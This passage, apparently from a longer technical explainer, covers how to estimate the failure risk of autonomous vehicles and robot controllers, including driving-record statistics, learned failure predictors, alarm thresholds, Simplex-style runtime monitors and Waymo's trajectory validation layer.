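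A driving record is weaker evidence when conditions change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and its operator wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs another 19 million miles, and if the assessor is 80% confident, it needs another 170 million. That is more than the original 69 million because the assessor's 90% confidence applied only to the first city.

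*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. At that confidence, a thousand winter traffic scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones.

Missing details in the record can also undermine the method. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that count a safety monitor's errors without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers. They found that even assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

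Another approach is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that about 1,000 test flights can't show that an aircraft type will go its whole life, which could be 100 million flights or more, without a software failure. But together with evidence from the software's development, they may justify confidence that a small fleet will have no such failure in its first six months. If it has none, those months become evidence for the next six with a larger fleet.

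### What 270 million driverless miles can bound

When Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper in 2020, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles autonomously. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles with no one at the wheel, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's simplest calculation.

With no fatalities, 270 million miles would give a 95% upper bound of 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. One fatality would raise the bound to 1.76, and two would raise it to 2.33. At the human rate, we would expect about three fatalities over that distance, so 270 million miles is enough to rule out a fatality rate several times the human one but not to show that the cars are modestly safer. The human rate is also only a rough comparison, because it is a national figure that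 includes roads where Waymo's cars have driven little or not at all.

More frequent events are much easier to measure. If the cars had 100 crashes of some kind, the upper bound would be only 18% above the observed rate. Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. With 100 crashes, that difference would be too large to be due to chance. But fewer injury crashes don't prove proportionally fewer deaths, because the rarest and most severe crashes may have different causes.

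The total also combines miles from different cities and software versions. If the current version had driven a tenth of the miles without a fatality, the upper bound on its fatality rate would be 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. If 0.1% of the miles were through road construction and none involved a fatality, the upper bound there would be about one per 90,000 miles.

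## Training a second model to predict failure

Counting past outcomes in similar states requires a rule for deciding which states are similar. Engineers can write one for measurements such as door width and light level, but nobody has a good hand-written measure of how similar two camera images are, or two 30-second recordings of a robot arm. A failure predictor learns from recorded outcomes which differences matter. It usually needs hundreds of labelled runs, and it scores every input, including inputs unlike anything in the record.

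The idea is about ten years old. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict from a drone's camera images when its vision system would fail. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained a model on past disengagements, in which a person had to take over from a self-driving car, to predict new ones up to seven seconds ahead. They treated the driving system as a black box, using only the car's state and the number of objects it had detected. Many newer predictors use information from inside the controller.

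### From recorded runs to an alarm

The procedure has four steps:

1. Label each past run as a success or a failure.
2. Decide what the predictor will read: the controller's inputs (such as camera images), its outputs (the movements it plans) or its internal states.
3. Train the predictor on some of the runs, and use a second group to choose between versions of it.
4. Set the alarm threshold on a third group, and measure the errors on a fourth.

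*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) divided one set of simulated runs into groups of 300, 50, 50 and 150. If the predictor must work on new tasks, the fourth group should contain tasks absent from the other three.

Labelling the training data is hard because each run has only one outcome, but the predictor has to give a score at every moment. A robot that drops a cup ten seconds into a run may have done nothing wrong in the first nine seconds. The methods below differ mainly in which moments of a failed run they label as failing.

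### Reading the controller's hidden states

*SAFE* (2025) labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. Its predictor takes as input the numbers in the controller's last layer, just before the controller turns them into movements. One version of the predictor scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The other uses an LSTM, a small network that retains information from one step to the next. Both add less than a millisecond per step.

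Scores also vary during successful runs, for example when the gripper closes, so SAFE's threshold changes with time. Engineers calculate the average score μ_t of successful runs at each step t and add a margin h_t. The alarm goes off when

s_t > μ_t + h_t,

where s_t is the current score. In a simple version, the margin is the same at every step. Conformal prediction sets it from further successful runs, using the most by which each run's score ever exceeds the average. Engineers can then limit the chance that a new successful run ever triggers a false alarm to, say, 10%, provided that conditions stay the same. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures.

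SAFE tested OpenVLA and two controllers from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0-FAST. In simulation, it held out three of ten tasks in one benchmark and one of four in another. On the held-out tasks, the predictor's average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for scores based on the controllers' own action probabilities.

A look-up in the same internal states came closer to SAFE's performance. It compared the current state's distance from the nearest states in past successes with its distance from the nearest states in past failures, and had an AUROC of 0.74 on new tasks. On familiar tasks, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the better version of SAFE. Training a predictor therefore improved on the look-up mainly for new tasks.

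An even simpler record can predict failure well on familiar tasks. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 runs released by the SAFE team, covering ten tasks. Predicting each run's outcome only from the robot's success rate on the same task in other runs gave an AUROC of 0.843. So a predictor can score well just by telling hard tasks from easy ones.

A predictor can also become unreliable when the scene or the instructions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) reran controllers with distracting objects in view or reworded instructions. It used these runs to train a SAFE-type predictor and set its threshold, then tested the predictor under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

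The main measure is the area under a curve traced by different alarm settings. Always predicting failure scores 0 on it, so the figures aren't comparable with ordinary AUROC. On a real robot arm, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. The π0 results look weaker on F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed.

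### Which moments of a failed run to learn from

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object that SAFE's labels teach a predictor to treat normal movements as failures. Their method also needs only one label per run, but it lets the training find the moment of failure. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, it applies the penalty

max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run).

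If the margin m is 0.5 and the highest scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the gap is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.2. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 0.5. A second penalty is based on the step at which the failed run's score jumps most, and it pushes the average score after that step above the average before it.

On new simulated tasks, the new method's balanced accuracy was 0.834 for OpenVLA and 0.892 for π0, compared with 0.775 and 0.801 for the better version of SAFE. On two groups of new tasks with a real arm, it was 0.914 and 0.972, compared with 0.797 and 0.878. Going back to labelling every moment of a failed run as failing, with the other settings unchanged, lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points. The new method's advantage was smaller on another simulated benchmark, where it scored 0.713 on new tasks and a nearest-neighbour look-up scored 0.704.

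The alarms gave little advance warning because they came close to the moment when the failure began, according to GPT-5.2's review of the videos. The alarm system took a thousandth of a second per judgment, while a vision-language model that watched the run took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) discard everything recorded after a failure begins. They reason that a predictor trained on images of a dropped cup learns to recognize the dropped cup rather than the loosening grip that precedes it. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the start of each failure from video, at about one cent per failed run. The dataset has 3,180 runs by two controllers, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

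They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the marked start. Their score is the average share of failures caught in time as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 40%. Raising alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20%. The table gives scores on familiar tasks, then on new ones:

| Test | Look-up by distance | SAFE, LSTM version | Trained on moments before failure |
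|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated tasks, π0.5 | 86%, 40% | 76%, 35% | 75%, 48% |
| Ten simulated tasks, GR00T | 71%, 29% | 74%, 51% | 71%, 47% |
| Larger simulated set, whole skills held out | 71%, 16% | 63%, 30% | 68%, 39% |
| Real arm | 43%, 20% | 45%, 25% | 48%, 26% |

The look-up uses the Mahalanobis distance to past successes and failures. On familiar simulated tasks it beat both trained predictors in two of the three tests, but it did no better than random alarms with new skills or new tasks on the real arm. The trained predictors weren't much better on the real arm. A nearest-neighbour look-up needed 3 gigabytes of memory in the larger simulated set, compared with 27 megabytes for the new predictor.

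*ActProbe* (2026), which uses only a controller's movement commands, reports earlier warnings than SAFE in its own tests. In the comparison by Podolinsky and colleagues, it scored only 14 to 30% on new tasks. They note that ActProbe's tests measured timing relative to the length of the run, without marking when failure began, which may explain part of the difference.

Podolinsky and colleagues also choose a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α and catches at least a share β of failures in time. The method gives no threshold if the data don't support one, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test set-ups, depending on the values of α and β. In the other set-ups, both limits held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86% of those set-ups.

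If a share f of all runs fail, the two targets imply that the chance that an alarm is right is at least

fβ / [fβ + (1 − f)α].

Suppose a predictor for the delivery robot catches 60% of failures in time and raises false alarms on 10% of successes. Across all doors, where 5% of attempts fail, only 24% of its alarms would be correct. At the narrow, dim doors, where 40% of attempts fail, 80% of its alarms would be correct if those rates stayed the same.

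### Forecasting what an action will lead to

A robot arm can be in a good position even when its next movement is about to knock over a stack of plates, so Liu and colleagues combine two scores. The first comes from a detector that uses only the camera images. They trained it to output 0 throughout a successful run and a risk that rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.

For the second score, another network takes the detector's summary of the current image and the controller's proposed movements, and predicts what the summary will be after those movements. The detector then scores this prediction. An alarm goes off if either score passes its threshold. The forecast reaches only one control step ahead for OpenVLA and ten for the other controllers.

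The main measure gives a monitor a higher score for catching failures early. A failure caught at time t in a run of length T scores 1 − t/T, and a missed failure scores 0. A success scores 1 if there is no false alarm. The final score is the mean of two averages, one over failures and one over successes, so a monitor that never raises an alarm gets 0.5.

With OpenVLA, the combined monitor scored 0.701 and SAFE scored 0.622. Counting a missed failure as 100%, the combined monitor's alarms came on average 33% of the way through failed runs, compared with 64% for SAFE. With π0, the scores were closer (0.780 and 0.758), and the combined monitor's alarms came slightly later than SAFE's. On a real robot, with 40 test runs for each of three tasks, ReAP did better than SAFE at stacking plates and picking up cubes but slightly worse at folding cloth.

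Most of the gain for OpenVLA came from the camera detector, which scored 0.671 without the forecast. The forecast alone scored 0.683. Its score fell to 0.618 when the team replaced the proposed movements with those from another run of the same task, so the forecast depends on what the robot is about to do.

### Measuring the warning time

Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so a monitor can look accurate just by flagging long runs. Li and colleagues tested this with a clock that receives no information about the robot and raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than nearly all successful runs. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for a published failure monitor. The clock matched or beat that monitor on four of five tasks.

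The lengths of the runs are enough to calculate the best balanced accuracy that any clock can reach:

½ × (1 + D),

where D is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successes that have ended and the share of failures that have. If 95% of successes and 5% of failures have ended by step 20, a clock that goes off then has a balanced accuracy of 0.95. In a new experiment with 816 runs of GR00T, the clock scored 0.500 when every run had the same length and 0.965 when runs stopped at success.

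Rewarding early alarms reduces this problem because the clock goes off late. On that measure, the clock never did significantly better than the published monitor. Another solution is to compare only runs that are still going at a given step, since the clock can't tell them apart. A quarter of the way through, the published monitor had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53 to 0.67 on the four tasks with enough runs. The balanced accuracies for Hide-and-Seek and ReAP may also include some credit for waiting if successful runs ended sooner than failed ones.

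Warning time is better measured from the alarm to the start of the failure. In two groups of simulated tasks in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the faster of two monitors raised 29 to 38% of its alarms before the failure began, and the slower one raised 7 to 21%. Some of these early alarms may be false alarms in runs that happened to fail later. Even a real warning helps only if something can still change the outcome. *AEGIS* (2026) switches to a stronger controller after a warning, but it stresses that predicting a failure accurately doesn't guarantee preventing it.

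### Seconds of warning in a car

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained predictors for three driving controllers on 132 simulated routes and tested them on 44 others. These controllers keep separate internal descriptions of each nearby road user, of the car itself and of the road. SRP gives each description a risk score and combines the scores as

log[average of exp(score)].

The combined score lies between the average and the highest score, so one dangerous vehicle still raises it clearly, even among many harmless ones. If nine scores are 0 and one is 5, the average is 0.5 but the combined score is 2.8. In training, a moment counts as dangerous if a collision, a traffic-signal violation or a departure from the route follows within two seconds.

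For the controller DriveTransformer, SRP's AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.715 for temporal consistency, a score based on how much the car's plans and controls change from one moment to the next. SRP also scored higher for the other two controllers, with 0.868 against 0.751 and 0.853 against 0.810.

With false alarms limited to 5% of safe moments, SRP warned of half the events in DriveTransformer's runs. It caught those events about 1.4 seconds ahead on average, or 0.70 seconds if missed events are counted as zero. Automatic braking could use such a short warning, but it would be too late for a driver who may need up to 15 seconds to take over.

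Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds for these warning times on the test routes. With thresholds fixed beforehand, temporal consistency did better than SRP for DriveTransformer, catching 60% of events with an average warning of 0.71 seconds, compared with 44% and 0.62 seconds for SRP. SRP still gave more warning for the other two controllers.

### Is access to the internal states necessary?

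SRP's results show that internal states contain information about coming failures, but a monitor might get the same information from the car's plans and motion. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path. They trained monitors on internal states, on outputs, and on both. For VAD, the outputs also included the car's present motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of failure:

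| What the monitor reads | Lane map off by more than 0.5 m | Planned path off by more than 2 m | Planned path touches the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| Outputs | 0.825 | 0.924 | 0.818 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.802 |

Monitors that read only outputs did better in all three cases than monitors that read only internal states, and adding internal states didn't improve them. The result for the planned path may be partly circular, because the monitor reads that path and failure is defined as the gap between it and the path a human driver took. Predicting contact with the road edge is a stricter test, since that monitor has no map. For planned paths that pass within a metre of another road user, internal states and outputs were equally good, at about 0.70.

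How useful internal states appear depends on what they are compared with. In a test that combined path errors with collisions, a predictor using internal states had an AUROC of 0.844. This was higher than the AUROC from the planned path and command (0.815) or from the car's motion and command (0.753), but lower than the 0.900 from the planned path, motion and command together.

A high AUROC can also have a simpler explanation. The driving command alone predicted errors in the car's heading with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharp curves, every monitor performed close to chance.

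The audit doesn't contradict SRP's results, because Liang and colleagues didn't test whether internal states add anything to a strong monitor trained on outputs. When they trained a version of temporal consistency on outcomes, SRP's lead in warning time shrank to less than 0.03 seconds for two of the three controllers. The audit is limited to two models and to recorded drives, in which the car never carried out VAD's plans. Still, it makes sense to start with a monitor that uses outputs and add internal states only if they improve it on the same test runs.

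### What the predictor inherits

A predictor trained on recorded failures can miss other kinds of failure. In one real-robot task in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures with one false alarm. It caught all six failures with the second cup but none of the four with the first. Those four runs had stopped before reaching any state that the monitor had learned to recognize.

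Monitors that don't train on failures avoid this bias. Agia developed one that looks for inconsistencies between a controller's successive plans, and another that checks whether the task is progressing. But they have to assume that failures look erratic or stalled. The SAFE team tested a version of the consistency check that used fewer action samples than the original. Its AUROC on new tasks averaged 0.65, compared with 0.78 for SAFE.

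A predictor that reads a controller's internal states isn't independent of that controller. If it reads only those states, it would miss the glass door from the earlier example, as the controller does. A predictor that reads only the planned movements would also miss the door, because the controller plans to drive straight ahead, as it would through an open doorway. ReAP's camera detector uses a separate image network, which might pick up a faint reflection that the controller ignores.

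This dependence matters most for failures that the tests didn't include. If a controller fails in 5% of test attempts and the predictor misses 20% of those failures, 1% of attempts fail without warning. That figure already includes cases in which both models misread the input in the same way, so it doesn't assume that their errors are independent. But it holds only while failures after deployment resemble those in the tests. If the delivery robot moves to a building with glass doors, the predictor could miss nearly every collision with them.

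## Turning the estimate into a monitor's decision

The chance of failure at which a runtime monitor should trigger the fallback depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

### Setting the limit from costs

Let p be the chance that the controller fails if the monitor lets it act. Letting it act is a mistake if it fails, and stopping it is a mistake if it would have succeeded. If these mistakes cost F and S, the monitor should let the controller act when

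p × F < (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p < S / (S + F).

If a failure counts as a loss of 3 and a needless stop as a loss of 1, the controller should stop when the chance of failure is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. At 20%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from acting and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from stopping, so the controller should act. At 30%, the expected losses are 0.9 and 0.7, so it should stop.

F is how much worse a failure is than stopping. For the delivery robot, F is nine minutes of the porter's time and S is one minute, which gives the same 10% limit as before.

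When some failures are worse than others, each kind needs its own loss value. At narrow, well-lit doors the robot fails in 9.2% of attempts, just under the limit, but 1.6% of attempts end in a collision. If a collision wastes 60 minutes more than a call, trying the door has an expected loss of 0.076 × 9 + 0.016 × 60 = 1.6 minutes. Calling the porter has an expected loss of 0.9 minutes, because the call may be needless, so the robot should call. At wide doors the expected loss is 0.2 minutes for trying and 1.0 minutes for calling, so it should drive through.

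### Acting on few cases

If only the average loss matters, the monitor can compare its best estimate with the limit. For harmful failures, engineers may prefer to use the upper confidence bound, because otherwise the robot might collide several times before they learn that the estimate was too low. At narrow, well-lit doors, 23 failures in 250 attempts give a 95% upper bound of about 13%, which is over the 10% limit even though the observed rate is under it. With no failures, the robot needs 29 attempts to bring the bound below 10%, or 11 to bring it below 25%.

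This caution means calling the porter at some doors that the robot could manage, so its record at those doors stops growing. Rigter and colleagues avoided this by using the optimistic end of the estimate. Where failures are harmful, engineers can instead have the robot try those doors with a person standing by.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 driving scenario in 10,000 would end in failure, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 1% of the other scenarios. In a million scenarios, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 failures. The other 999,900 scenarios produce 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 112 is real.

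An alarm therefore raises the estimated chance of failure from 0.01% to 0.9%. Under the cost rule, the fallback is worthwhile only if a failure is more than 111 times as bad as a needless intervention. Easing off the accelerator for two seconds would probably meet that condition, but emergency braking on a highway might not. If one needless stop in 100 caused a crash, then over about 10,000 alarms the monitor would cause about 100 crashes and prevent at most 90.

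For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. Requiring a second monitor to agree can also help. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, 45% of the alarms they agreed on would be real. If it made the same errors as the first, it would add nothing.

A summary score can hide many false alarms. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, tested a monitor for driving controllers and reported an F₃ score of 0.899. The formula is

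F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R),

where P is the share of takeovers that were necessary and R is the share of violations that a takeover preceded. It gives much more weight to R, so a monitor that caught every violation could score 0.899 even if 53% of its takeovers were needless. The test routes also contained many staged hazards. On ordinary roads, where hazards are rarer, a larger share of takeovers would probably be needless.

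### A complex controller, a simple one and a switch

The standard structure for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says the architecture was originally meant for testing new controllers safely on critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one. For the delivery robot, it might only stop or back away from the door.

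The switch must act while the machine is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can restore safety without breaking a limit on the way. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a switch for a parcel robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. In advance, they calculated the positions and headings from which each trusted controller could return to the path, for different degrees of curvature. While the robot drives, the switch repeats three steps:

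1. It predicts where the learned controller's next command would take the robot.
2. It checks whether at least one trusted controller could recover from there, given the bends ahead.
3. If so, it allows the command. If not, it gives control to the trusted controller that passed the previous check.

These checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. In a simulation that used the same equations as the calculations, looking one step ahead was enough. The team then used a more realistic simulator to find out how far ahead the switch had to look on a physical robot.

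This switch depends only on whether recovery is possible, so it doesn't need an estimate of p(s). But its equations describe the robot's motion and not its perception, so a failure rate from recorded outcomes can give a second reason to switch, for example in places where the camera often misses glass doors.

Jäger and colleagues also considered two alternatives to switching. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands, but conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command leads straight into it. A safety filter changes the learned controller's command as little as possible, but near a safety limit it can turn on and off rapidly, which causes jerky movement and wears out the motors.

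### Warning time and stopping time

An alarm must come early enough for the fallback to work. A vehicle travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, covers a distance of vt + v²/(2a) before it stops. Dividing by v gives the warning time it needs before hitting a stationary obstacle:

warning time = t + v/(2a).

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the required warning time is 1.3 seconds at 30 miles per hour and 2.4 seconds at 60. The SRP predictor warned of the events it caught about 1.4 seconds ahead on average, which is barely enough at 30 miles per hour and too late at 60.

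A driver who needs up to 15 seconds to take over can't help in either case. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) note in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that people often question whether handing over to a driver is practical, because perception systems can't look far enough ahead. Handing over works better when the machine can wait safely, as the delivery robot can in front of a door.

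### Preventing rapid switching

Hysteresis prevents rapid switching like that seen in the Oxford tests by using separate limits for taking control away and giving it back. For example, a monitor could stop the controller when the chance of failure rises above 25% and let it resume only when the chance falls below 15%.

Jäger and colleagues apply this to the robot's deviation from its path, measured as

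V = xᵀPx,

where x contains the sideways error and the heading error, and P sets their weights. When V is at most c, the trusted controller is certain to bring the robot back to the path. The learned controller gets control back only when V is at most αc, with α between 0 and 1, so a smaller α brings the robot closer to the path first.

ARGUS uses a run of recent checks instead. For every camera frame, it predicts the next three seconds and records whether it finds a hazard. It takes over when the number of recent checks showing a possible collision or a missed stop signal exceeds a threshold, and returns control only after a full run of clear checks. This filters out errors in single frames, but not errors that persist, such as those from a dirty lens. It also delays takeovers. If a takeover required four positive checks at 20 per second, a car at 30 miles per hour would travel two metres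 between the first and the fourth.

With ARGUS, three driving controllers completed 33 to 40% of 220 simulated routes without a violation, up from 14 to 17%. ARGUS's fallback could steer around obstacles as well as brake. None of the controllers completed any of 20 longer and harder routes, with or without ARGUS.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
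| Hand over to a person | The machine can wait safely | Too slow in an emergency |
| Slow down | Many alarms are false | May only soften a collision |
| Restrict the inputs | Tests have located the dangerous region | No protection elsewhere |
| Choose another route | The estimate is available early | Needs another route |
| Stop | Standing still is safe | Dangerous on a highway |

Pomerleau's vehicle slowed down when its network reconstructed the road poorly, and O'Brien and colleagues capped one input, the goal distance. A safety layer can also give the controller a chance to correct itself. In a driving simulation in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer passed the position of a missed obstacle back to the planner. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs, whereas in a similar test without this feedback it always stopped.

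A robot can also avoid danger in advance by choosing another route. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) assign every stretch of a map a travel time and a chance of failure. The planner then minimizes the expected total time, including recovery from failures. Suppose the delivery robot can take a one-minute route through a narrow, dim door, where it has a 40% chance of a failure that adds ten minutes. The expected time is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 minutes. A route of two and a half minutes through wide doors, with a 1% chance of the same failure, has an expected time of 2.6 minutes, so the planner chooses it.

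The failure estimates come from two stages of training. One network learns which parts of an image will cause the robot's stereo camera to misjudge depth, using a depth camera to provide the right answers. Other networks learn from those parts of the image, and from recorded interventions, whether the robot is about to fail. Splitting the problem this way reduces the number of failures needed for training. The robot updates its estimate for a stretch of the map with

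new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds from the latest image − starting log-odds,

where the log-odds of a probability p are log[p / (1 − p)]. If the starting estimate is 5% and an image indicates a 50% chance of failure, the new estimate is 50%. A second such image raises it to 95%. This is too confident if both images contain the same misleading reflection, because the formula treats them as independent evidence.

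Rabiee and colleagues compared their method with a planner that counts past failures on each stretch:

| Test in a new environment | Tasks | Completed with image-based estimates | Completed with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulation | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The counting planner can learn to avoid a place only after failing there, whereas the image-based one can recognize a similar hazard the first time it sees it. Each real-robot test is so small that its difference could be due to chance, but the simulation provides stronger evidence. The networks correctly predicted over 70% of failures, and their errors mostly involved causes that looked very different from those in the training data.

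### Safe actions that ruin the mission

A monitor that checks only for immediate danger can approve a series of safe actions that make the task impossible. The delivery robot could turn away from one difficult door after another until its battery was too low to reach the customer.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studied this problem in simulation. A car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri introduced faults into its high-level commands, such as a skipped checkpoint. Their monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission.

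In 108 runs per method, the mission succeeded 44% of the time without a monitor and 73% of the time with the new monitor. The success rate was also 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only vehicle safety, which detected none of the mission faults. When a learned controller gave the commands, the new monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%, although this test had only 36 runs per method.

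With one step of lookahead, the mission succeeded in 52% of runs, with about 17 fallback interventions per run. With four steps, success rose to 72% and interventions fell to about five. Looking beyond four steps brought almost no further improvement. In runs without faults, however, the share of feasible commands that the monitor wrongly rejected rose from 1% with one step to 8% with four.

Better detection alone would not prevent all the remaining failures. Tsai and Hariri analyzed 30 failed runs. The fallback had activated in all of them, and detection was late or absent in only nine. The fallback could only slow down and follow the lane, so it could not plan a new route to a missed checkpoint.

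### Can an estimate lift a safety restriction?

A monitor can add a restriction, such as a lower speed, when the estimated risk is high. Engineers disagree about whether it may also lift a restriction when the estimate is low.

*ReSonAte* (2021) uses estimates to add restrictions. If the estimated risk passes a threshold, a car stops or an underwater vehicle surfaces. A false alarm then mostly causes a delay, if the fallback is safe, and a missed danger leaves the vehicle with its usual protection. Lifting a restriction removes some of that protection, so a wrong estimate can cause harm that the restriction would have prevented.

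A suspicion may be enough to justify slowing down, but lifting a restriction requires stronger evidence, perhaps thousands of attempts without a harmful failure. Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards prohibit the safety layer from using machine-learning outputs that nobody can verify.

The case for lifting restrictions is that always assuming the worst case makes machines slow or useless in ordinary conditions. Schneider and colleagues argue that systems should instead adapt to their current situation and abilities, but acknowledge that safety designs typically take responsibility away from the learned component.

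*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the distance between two vehicles. If friction with the road limits its braking, the vehicle in front needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The traditional worst case is the highest possible friction, because the vehicle in front could then stop in the shortest distance. At 20 m/s, it would stop in 20 metres with a friction coefficient of 1, and in 41 metres with 0.5. A learned model that correctly estimates 0.5 lets the vehicle behind follow about 20 metres closer, but if the true value is 1, that gap is 20 metres too short.

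In Groß and colleagues' simplest design, the vehicle uses the estimate only if the uncertainty about whether it is too low is below a fixed limit. Otherwise, the vehicle assumes the worst case. Another design adjusts the limit to the situation, because a collision at low speed does less damage. They conclude that taking the situation into account can improve performance.

Bansal and colleagues try to prove when a learned output may be used to relax a restriction. Their safety layer uses lidar to detect obstacles that the learned system misses, and it brakes even for some obstacles in the next lane. They let the layer use the learned system's lane detection to brake less for those obstacles. In simulations with a missed obstacle in the next lane, the car completed its route in seven of ten runs with the lane information and one of ten without it. There were no collisions. However, the obstacles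 were stationary, there was no other traffic, and the test assumed that lane detection was correct.

The proof allows the safety layer to use a learned function only if that function neither feeds into nor depends on the learned obstacle detector. Lane detection meets this condition, but a step that prepares images for the obstacle detector does not, because one fault there could make both the detector and the safety layer miss the same obstacle.

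This condition is about how information flows, and doesn't guarantee that errors are statistically independent. In the experiment, one network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same sensors, so a single problem could affect both. Suppose a lane error alone has a 10% chance of making the car fail, a missed obstacle has a 50% chance, and a lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. When both errors occur, the paper's formula gives a 32.5% chance of failure, compared with 10% if the safety layer ignores the lane information and 55% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and argue that a car that misreads its lane is unsafe anyway. The added risk depends on how often the two errors coincide, which the experiment didn't measure.

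## Runtime monitors in driverless cars

The driverless taxi company Waymo and the chip maker NVIDIA both pair a learned driving model with a second system, much as the Simplex architecture does. In the descriptions discussed here, neither company mentions using similar past cases to estimate during a drive how likely the car is to succeed. Waymo does use recorded outcomes to decide which software to release and where its cars may go.

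### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025, describes how the company's cars plan their movements. A large AI model combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory. A separate onboard layer then verifies the trajectory.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, adds that this layer also uses AI. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against traffic laws and physical limits, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo doesn't say in either post whether the car then brakes, takes another path or pulls over. It also doesn't say how many dangerous trajectories the layer misses or how many safe ones it rejects.

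Waymo's driving model produces "signals for trajectory validation" along with the trajectory itself, so the validation layer, which Waymo calls independent, may get some of its information from the model it is checking. If the layer relies on the model's list of objects, it will miss any barrier that the model misses, though it might still catch the barrier if it processes the lidar data separately. Waymo doesn't say which design it uses.

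Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defends this kind of safeguard in the Axios article *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He says pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into steering commands, can't meet Waymo's safety standard at its present scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favor a company with years of testing behind it, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove there is a faster way.

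Waymo doesn't list its physical limits in these posts. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of its own in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them is the smallest safe gap to the vehicle in front:

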